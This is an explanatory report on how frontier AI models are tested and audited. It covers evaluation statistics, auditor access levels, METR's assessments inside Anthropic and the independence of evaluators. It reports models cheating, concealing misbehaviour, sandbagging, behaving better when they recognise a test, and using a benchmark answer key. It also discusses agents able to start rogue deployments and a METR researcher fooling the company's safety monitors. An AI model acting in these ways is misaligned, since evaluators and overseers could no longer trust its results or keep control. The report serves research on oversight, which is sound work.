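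This allows a developer to try far more situations than its staff could act out by hand. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company's automated audit covered thousands of simulated scenarios and that Opus 5.5 got the best results of any model so far. A good result means the auditor provoked little behaviour that the judge recognised as bad. The auditor may have missed the situations that matter, or the judge may have read an ordinary mistake as a lie. The scores can also conflict with other measures. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi notes that data from Petri, an automated auditor, conflicted with Anthropic's own finding that the model was more likely than recent ones to mention that it might be in a test.

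Models that recognise a test may behave better in it than they would elsewhere, so a model that passes may still be unsafe. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured because these problems were fairly obvious and OpenAI had found and shared incidents of its own. METR thought OpenAI would therefore probably notice worse tendencies too. It might be more worried if a future model showed far fewer problems, since the model could have learned to hide them. METR said evaluators can't rule this out by testing a model before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

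### What developers disclose

Developers usually publish their results in the model card, or "system card", that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deceiving users about code, ignoring warnings and exploiting a planted temptation. It also covers outside tests by AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluation company. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, groups many of its capability tests by the threshold they help to assess, so it is easier to see what each test is for.

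Readers also need to know how the developer got its scores. In its guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim they are testing, the exact version and safeguards, the harness, the budget and their checks for errors. Those checks can change a result substantially. METR first estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 after reviewers accounted for cheating. Other errors include tasks that are impossible because a file is missing, answers that the model saw in training, and refusals that the scoring program counts as inability. The guidance leaves open how outsiders should test for misconduct.

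Two proposals from 2025 would standardise this reporting. STREAM, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, covers chemical and biological tests. Developers would explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions, and the proposal includes a three-page template. Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed "audit cards", which would add facts about the evaluators, such as their backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. They found that most existing evaluation reports left these out. More recently, Free Systems' *Model Cards* has turned developers' reports into trading cards, so that readers can compare the safety evidence for different models and look for gaps.

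The reports on Claude Opus 5.5 show why such details matter. Anthropic judged that the model was far from replacing its researchers and that AI had not doubled the company's pace of development for a sustained period. Its system card says that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026) tested the model's research abilities with five tasks over ten working days, but states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only Anthropic's summary could easily think that outsiders had checked the threshold.

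## How much does a passed test tell us?

If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of refusing all 300, assuming the trials are independent. The testers can't rule out a rate of 0.5%, because a model with that rate would refuse all 300 more than one time in five. Over a billion similar requests, a failure rate of 1% would mean ten million failures.

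These numbers are illustrative, and 1% is an upper limit, so the true rate could be zero. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Testers would therefore need about three million trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Testers learn much less from 300 rewordings of one request than from 300 different requests.

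The same arithmetic applies to published results, such as GPT-6 Astra's lack of failures in the test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident. Zero failures in 100 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%, and zero in 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1%. Either would be a big improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 48%, but the difference between them would matter a lot for a product with millions of users.

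Other tests lead to a verdict on the model as a whole. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 60% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones. These figures are also illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 models and compares this test with one that flags 95% of the dangerous models.

| | Detection rate 60% | Detection rate 95% |
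|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 40 | 5 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 4.5% | 0.6% |

A pass on the weaker test roughly halves the estimated chance that a model is dangerous, from 10% to 4.5%. If half of all models were dangerous, instead of 10%, a pass would still leave a 30% chance. The test is more useful when a model fails it. At the 10% rate, it flags 60 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 57% chance of being dangerous.

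Running the weaker test twice would raise the detection rate to 84% if its misses were random. But if dangerous models pass for a consistent reason, such as a skill the test doesn't cover, the second run will miss the same models.

### Why tests miss dangerous models

Nobody knows the detection rate of most tests of frontier models, but several things are known to lower it.

A passed test may tell us little if the testers failed to bring out what the model can do, a problem called weak elicitation. Before 2025, AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out nearly everything a well-motivated attacker could get from a model. It considered the science too young to certify any system as safe. Testers now have better methods, but the models are also harder to measure, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call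 sandbagging, and better prompts and tools may not help against that.

Testers also can't cover every use. They have to guess which abilities will matter and who will misuse them, and choose which models to test. AISI concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best available, and acknowledged that this could miss other dangerous ones.

Results can also depend on who the user appears to be. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the non-profit AI lab Transluce in August 2026. Coding tools often give a model the user's email address, so the researchers used email addresses to supply different identities and kept the tasks the same. They used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. For each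 identity, Claude answered about 100 items in each of four tasks. It predicted its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline harmful requests.

The average differences were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI rather than a member of the general public, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems. Its grades were 0.11 points lower out of ten, and it refused about as often. The effects were much larger for a few people. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary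 users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

None of these shifts is dangerous, and several concern what a model says about itself instead of what it does. But many safety tests use invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that depends on real ones. Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either, since in the comparison across models, the latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity or a possible test in fewer than 3% of their reasoning records.

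*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that AI agents in simulated negotiations misbehaved towards the other party in 2.6% of runs without a user present, and in 5.5% when the user took part. Simplified versions of the user, including one who stayed passive, still raised the rate to about 4%. A developer who tested agents only without a user would have found about half as much of this misconduct as one who included a user. The result also goes against the common assumption that models behave better when someone is watching.

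### Models that recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. It asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). Its main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

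The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming they answered honestly. The scores also depend on which transcripts are used to represent real use. Every model in the study judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use, and Li and colleagues found that this kind of difference could change which models seemed best at spotting tests.

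Models also appear to recognise tests without being asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Anthropic examined its models' internal activity. Anthropic found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to share them. In a different evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that testers who rely on what a model writes will miss many cases of test recognition.

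The best evidence that recognising a test changes what a model does comes from experiments in which researchers altered that recognition. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about the situation, and less often when researchers added reasoning about being tested. Anthropic inhibited one of Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test and found a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour, according to the model's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Random changes to the model had much smaller effects, so the increase probably wasn't just a result of altering the model. Even with the representation inhibited, Opus 4.6 misbehaved less often than an unaltered earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

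A model that knows it is being tested may look safer in more than one way. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports that when researchers told models they were being evaluated, the models distorted information less and took fewer risky paths, but also underperformed slightly more. Underperforming on a test for dangerous abilities would make a model look safer because it would appear less capable.

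Telling a model that it is not being tested doesn't stop it from treating a test as possible. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a real deployment still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested. The estimates were higher when the text was written in the style of an AI researcher.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how much this could matter. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer's limit for real use is 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model will pass the test but scheme 25% of the time in real use, which is over the limit. More runs of the same test would only measure the 5% more precisely. To find the gap, testers have to compare the model's behaviour in test-like and realistic conditions.

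If a model breaks into a computer in a test, it can break into that computer, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim that a model rarely misbehaves is much weaker, because recognising the test could change how it behaves. High scores also need checking. In a test of web research called BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the answer key and used it, so its score partly reflected its ability to cheat.

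Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not fully complete its assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model recognised that it was being tested, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. METR (2026), another outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the same model and agreed that the risk of its misaligned actions leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR also suspected that similar behaviours had gone undetected, and asked Anthropic to investigate test recognition more deeply. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests for deception need access to a model's internals, because models increasingly adapt their responses to the test.

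Another option is to study real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, favours sampling a model's behaviour when nothing signals to it that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help people anticipate problems. Both spoke to Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Sampling would avoid the artificial settings that let models detect tests, and could catch problems that are already common. But if a failure occurs once in a million conversations, reviewers would need to check about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example, and some of the harm would have happened by then.

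### Automated auditors that change their minds

An automated auditor's scores can depend heavily on how researchers set it up. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the automated auditor Petri. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited two models, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on coding work. They looked for obedience to harmful instructions, sycophancy (here, supporting a bad change because the user pushed for it) and reward hacking (here, using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task). The researchers ran nearly every combination 20 times, and a panel of three other models scored the results from 1 to 10.

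In some runs, the auditor could also look through a real codebase, which earlier research suggested would make its scenarios more realistic. With Grok as the auditor, the average score for reward hacking fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one model and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, scores were already near the minimum without the codebase. In other runs, the auditor got records of how the model under test had behaved on a related benchmark. Reward hacking scores rose in all four pairings of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

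The tested models were the same throughout. A developer that treated a score above 3 as a failure could have passed or failed the same model by giving the auditor a codebase or taking it away.

It isn't clear which score was closer to the truth. The codebase may have made the auditor less inventive, in which case the low scores missed real misconduct. Or the models may take fewer shortcuts when the work looks real, in which case the high scores exaggerated the problem. A short summary of the benchmark produced most of the increase by itself, so the benchmark records were less useful than they seemed. When the researchers described reward hacking differently, the records didn't clearly change the scores, though the codebase still lowered them in three of the four pairings. Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two kinds of misconduct.

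Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before relying on the results. In July 2026, Anthropic gave a related warning about the failure rates from its own searches for misconduct, because the searches aimed for interesting failures and researchers had often tailored the scenarios to the models they were working with. A model may therefore have a lower rate only because nobody found a scenario that made it fail. Automated auditors are good at finding examples of misconduct for people to investigate, but a low failure rate is weak evidence that a model is safe.

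### Audits that expire

Even a perfect audit describes only the system that the auditor tested, and companies that build products on another company's model don't control when that model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long a bias audit stays accurate by having language models act as venture capital investors. Each model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The study collected 248,400 decisions in three rounds over 13 months, ending in October 2026.

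The first round, in September 2025, included four models. A year later, their providers had retired two, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. It received exactly the same prompts, but its pattern of bias had changed. Its preference for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French names over white American ones (0.30 standard deviations in 2025) disappeared.

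The evidence that the overall pattern changed is fairly strong (p = 0.005), but it is weaker for each particular change. The study used only 36 founder names, and none of the individual changes was statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for this and for the number of comparisons. Facchini also could not tell what, if anything, OpenAI had changed.

Replacing a model had clearer effects. All four newer models differed from their predecessors in their overall pattern of bias, though three of the comparisons also spanned a year. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it did invest, gave them about €30,000 more. The newer model funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the size of investments would have thought the bias had shrunk.

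The old audits were still useful as a warning. Every model favoured elite universities in every run on the original pitch, so an audit of one model gave a good idea of what to look for in the next. It just couldn't say how large the effect would be or which decisions it would affect. (Facchini doesn't claim that this preference is unfair, only that it is large enough to track.)

Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but New York's law lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes and recording the exact version behind every response. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has less of a problem because it chooses when to update. An audit can also go out of date when the model stays the same. AISI suggests testing again when a model gets new tools, such as web search,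 or when outsiders release software that makes it more capable.

### False assurance and the burden of proof

Some campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction think that testing does more harm than good. They argue that when experts disagree about a danger this large, companies should have to show that their work is safe before going ahead. Testing by outsiders reverses this, because companies carry on unless someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous. Even then, there may be no rule that forces the company to stop. The campaigners say that testing also reassures politicians and draws people and money away from efforts to pass such rules. They also doubt that the evaluators are independent.

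The evidence in this section supports part of that case. Tests miss things, often for reasons nobody can measure, so a policy of releasing every model that passes will let some dangerous ones through. The claim that testing has held back regulation is plausible but harder to assess, because that would require evidence about what politicians and funders would have done without testing.

Defenders of testing reply that the burden of proof was already on the public. Where no law restricts a product, a company can sell it, and anyone who wants a restriction has to make the case for one. Test results can help make that case. AISI points out that they can also help developers improve their safeguards, for instance by showing which attacks get through. And a law requiring developers to show that their systems are safe would also depend on tests. Since 1962, US drug makers have had to show that a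 new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and they do so largely with trials.

So testing is compatible with either burden of proof, but the choice affects how good the tests have to be. A regulator might allow a release only if the chance of danger is below 1%. With the illustrative figures from the start of this section, a test that wrongly flags 5% of safe models would then need to flag more than 91% of dangerous ones, and the developer would need evidence that it did. A 60% detection rate would not be enough. Under a rule that allows release unless a test finds danger, the test with the 60% rate would clear 895 of the 1,000 models, including 40 dangerous ones. If nobody knows the detection rate, a developer could release a model that passed the test under the second rule but not under the first.

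The campaigners' objection is strongest for models that are clearly capable of doing serious harm. The safety of these models depends on safeguards and on how they choose to behave, and behaviour is what is most distorted when a model recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, similarly argues that as models reach the top of capability tests, whether they would use a dangerous ability matters as much as whether they have it. For these models, a pass alone should not be enough to justify release.

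The case for testing is stronger when a model falls well short of a dangerous ability even though testers tried hard to bring it out, and there is no sign of sandbagging. It is also stronger when a test reproduces a known fault, because developers can then fix the fault and check the fix on new cases. In both situations, it helps to decide beforehand what will happen if the model fails the test.

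Requiring developers to show that their models are safe can also keep safe models from being released. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 models are safe, and a regulator with only the weak test would have to hold all of them back. That is easier to justify for a model that could help someone start a pandemic than for one whose mistakes would do little harm.

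## What makes an auditor independent and well informed enough?

To check a developer's claim, an outside auditor needs access to the evidence for it. The public can rely on the auditor's findings only if the developer doesn't control what the auditor examines or publishes. Meeting both conditions is hard because the developer owns nearly everything the auditor needs to see and can set terms for access.

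### What each kind of access lets an auditor check

Anyone can query a finished product to check whether it refuses a harmful request, but this doesn't show why it refuses. The model may lack the ability to help, or its safeguards may have blocked the answer, in which case someone who bypasses them could still get help. To tell which, an auditor needs a version of the model without safeguards. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that comparing the two versions also shows how much the safeguards achieve.

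Access to a model's internals, such as the numbers it learned in training, allows stronger tests. For example, a program can search much more efficiently for prompts that defeat the safeguards if it can see how the model processes each one. Seeing the training data helps the auditor interpret the results. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could draw a unicorn by writing code for a graphics package. This looked impressive, but Bucknall and colleagues note that the model may have seen many such drawings in training.

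Other claims are about the company's evidence or conduct, and checking them requires internal documents. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR had some non-public material to compare it with, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Internal documents can also show how much doubt a company left out of its public statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR could read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that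 one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Documents may describe only how a company is supposed to make decisions, so auditors also need to ask staff what happens in practice. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

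| Access | A claim it helps to check | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Query the finished product | The product refuses to help write malware | What the model could do if someone got round its safeguards |
| Test a version without safeguards | The model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon | Ability that the model hides or the testers fail to bring out |
| Inspect the model's internals | The model did not underperform on purpose | Risks from the company's other models |
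| Read internal documents and data | The company ran the tests it describes, and they support its conclusion | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
| Interview staff | The company follows its release rules under deadline pressure | Anything the staff don't know or are afraid to say |

None of this helps if the auditor tests a different model from the one customers use. A developer could supply a cautious version for the audit and sell a more useful one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it, so that auditors and customers can confirm they have the same version.

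Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If they send the questions through the developer's computers, the developer could record them and train the next model on them. Some developers promise not to keep the questions. A technical alternative is to run the test in a sealed computing environment that neither side can look into. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

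### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues published a proposal for frontier AI auditing in January 2026. They define it as third-party work that verifies developers' safety and security claims and evaluates their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors must have deep, secure access to non-public information, so testing only the public product would not count.

The audit would cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. It would assess four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues give several examples of how a narrower audit could mislead. A company might control its flagship model well but give a riskier version to one customer. It might also protect its public service carefully but store the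 model insecurely, so that a thief could copy it and run it without the safeguards.

The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level doesn't mean the company did well.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
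| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, including versions with safety filters off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more, with partial access to model internals, training logs, incident records and staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; secret models; sophisticated fraud |
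| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the auditors' monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several separate teams, with surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

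At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-4 is meant for situations where that assumption would be unsafe, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

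Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

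The levels are useful because they make auditors state what they took on trust. But the lists of what each level can find are expert judgements, not measured detection rates. Several of the proposal's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or other organisations that assess AI companies, and would benefit if more companies needed audits.

### METR's two risk assessments of 2026

METR carried out two assessments in 2026 that went well beyond testing a single model before release. The first, in February and March, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the companies themselves used those models. Some also told METR privately about incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved.

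METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

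A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software monitors that watch the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. The most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. METR therefore concluded that these models would find the monitors very hard to beat, which it could not have established by testing a public product.

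METR says this access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats of its earlier projects. Its progress report, written for supporters, does not list what the four companies withheld.

In the second assessment, from August to October, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

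METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Progress on that index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

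Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures show readers where the gaps are, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, which matters more than usual because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

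METR published a separate review of what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). An evaluator without inside access would have struggled to make that criticism.

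The formal terms of an assessment don't always predict how much the public sees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto the whole review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had much less confidential evidence to reveal than the team that spent eleven weeks at the company.

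### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

Developers do most of the published testing of frontier models themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per system card. The same few evaluators appear in several developers' reports, and some receive funding from developers they help to evaluate. The rest of the money comes largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. These findings cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be other financial ties.

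An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. An experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays can help. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, auditors at the lower levels would disclose their financial ties, and from AAL-3 upwards someone other than the audited company would have to pay them.

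METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments and model evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it still depends on AI companies. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them, and a developer that disliked its findings could refuse to give it access again.

In a 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the terms that eight companies offered outside evaluators. It recorded no terms for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The information about the other five comes largely from the companies themselves.

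| Company | Deepest access for outsiders | Longest continuous access before release | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early versions of the model | Not stated | Evaluators could publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | A version without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks | Company approval for work before release; none for independent tests of the released model |
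| Google DeepMind | The model with its safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Company staff wrote the reports |
| xAI | A version without safety training or filters | More than five weeks | Evaluators could publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | A version without safety training or filters | Not stated | Evaluators could publish without approval after release |

Companies that gave evaluators good terms in one respect often gave them poor terms in another. xAI offered deep access for the longest period but did not name its evaluators, so readers can't judge how independent they were. Google DeepMind paid its outside testers and let them choose their own methods, but its own experts rated the severity of the problems, so a tester could find a serious hazard and have no say in how the company described it.

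Some of these terms have since changed, most of all at Anthropic.

### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, however, whereas Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators this access is voluntary. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation.

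Anthropic had also signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside evaluators. In October it announced that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access and that METR would publish its results. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that publishing some of the relevant information would help criminals or competitors, so trusted outsiders should examine it and report their conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

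Chiodo thinks Amodei's plan is extremely naive, because auditors who have a desk at the company and go for drinks with its staff on Fridays will make friends there and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in an interview with Krywko.

This objection is awkward for Chiodo, who also says that auditors need access to people above all. An auditor who visits twice a year is less likely to make friends, but also less likely to hear that a team has been skipping a safety check. Rotating staff and limiting moves between auditor and company could reduce the danger while preserving access. Brundage and colleagues propose limiting such moves, with a waiting period in both directions.

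METR's November findings are some evidence against immediate capture. After weeks inside Anthropic, METR staff said publicly that the company might already have crossed a warning threshold and had redacted most of the best evidence. But friendships and shared assumptions take time to form, so the findings are only weak evidence of how an evaluator would behave after three years.

Chiodo and Edwards also object to Anthropic's control over what the evaluators publish. Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that the evaluators would be free of Anthropic's editorial control. Yet under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic may redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, though not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Chiodo said a company that reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already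 lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction to be a political and commercial question, whatever the rules are.

Some right to redact is hard to avoid, because nobody wants an auditor to publish a working method for getting round a model's safeguards, and a company that expected to lose its trade secrets would not let auditors see them. But the word "proprietary" could cover almost anything a company knows about its own research. A redaction can both protect a real trade secret and hide an embarrassing fact, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered.

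It helps if the evaluator can see the full text and comment on what the company removed. METR could do both earlier in the year when it examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the redactions as well as the argument. Brundage and colleagues would go further by giving the unredacted audit to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. At AAL-3, an oversight body could also inspect the auditors' work. Someone other than the company and its auditor could then judge whether a redaction was justified.

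Even an evaluator with full access and freedom to publish needs employees who are willing to talk. Employees who are unsure what they may share will probably say less. Companies could reduce that uncertainty by agreeing with evaluators beforehand on what staff may discuss. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected whistleblowing channels for concerns outside such an agreement.

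## How do experts rank testing and auditing among governance measures?

Auditing AI companies takes money and political effort that governments could spend on other measures. Expert surveys seem to conflict on whether audits deserve priority. In early 2025, a panel of 24 American experts placed mandatory audits among the least promising of 11 types of policy for preventing an AI catastrophe. In February 2025, 44 civil-society organisations ranked mandatory third-party audits second on a list of ten priorities. In 2023, 50 of 51 experts agreed that the leading AI companies should commission outside audits of their models.

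Much of the disagreement arises because researchers asked experts different questions. Some asked what companies or governments should do, some asked what would reduce risk if it were done well, and others asked what was likely to happen. An expert could believe, without contradiction, that audits are desirable, that they would work under a competent regulator, and that the US Congress will never require them.

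### What companies and governments should do

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 92 experts invited in April and May 2023, 51 responded, including 25 who worked at such companies. They rated 50 statements about what the companies should do, from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

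Of the experts who replied, 98% agreed that the companies should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and commission third-party model audits and external red teams. Even if all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed about third-party audits, 54% of those invited would still have agreed.

The survey is much less useful for ranking measures, because a majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 statements and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Four other practices also reached 98% agreement. Third-party model audits had a slightly higher mean rating than red teaming, but the two would have tied if the one person who strongly disagreed with red teaming had chosen "neither agree nor disagree".

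Larger differences appear further down the list. The table shows the statements most relevant to testing and auditing.

| AGI companies should... | Strongly agree | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 86% | 1.88 |
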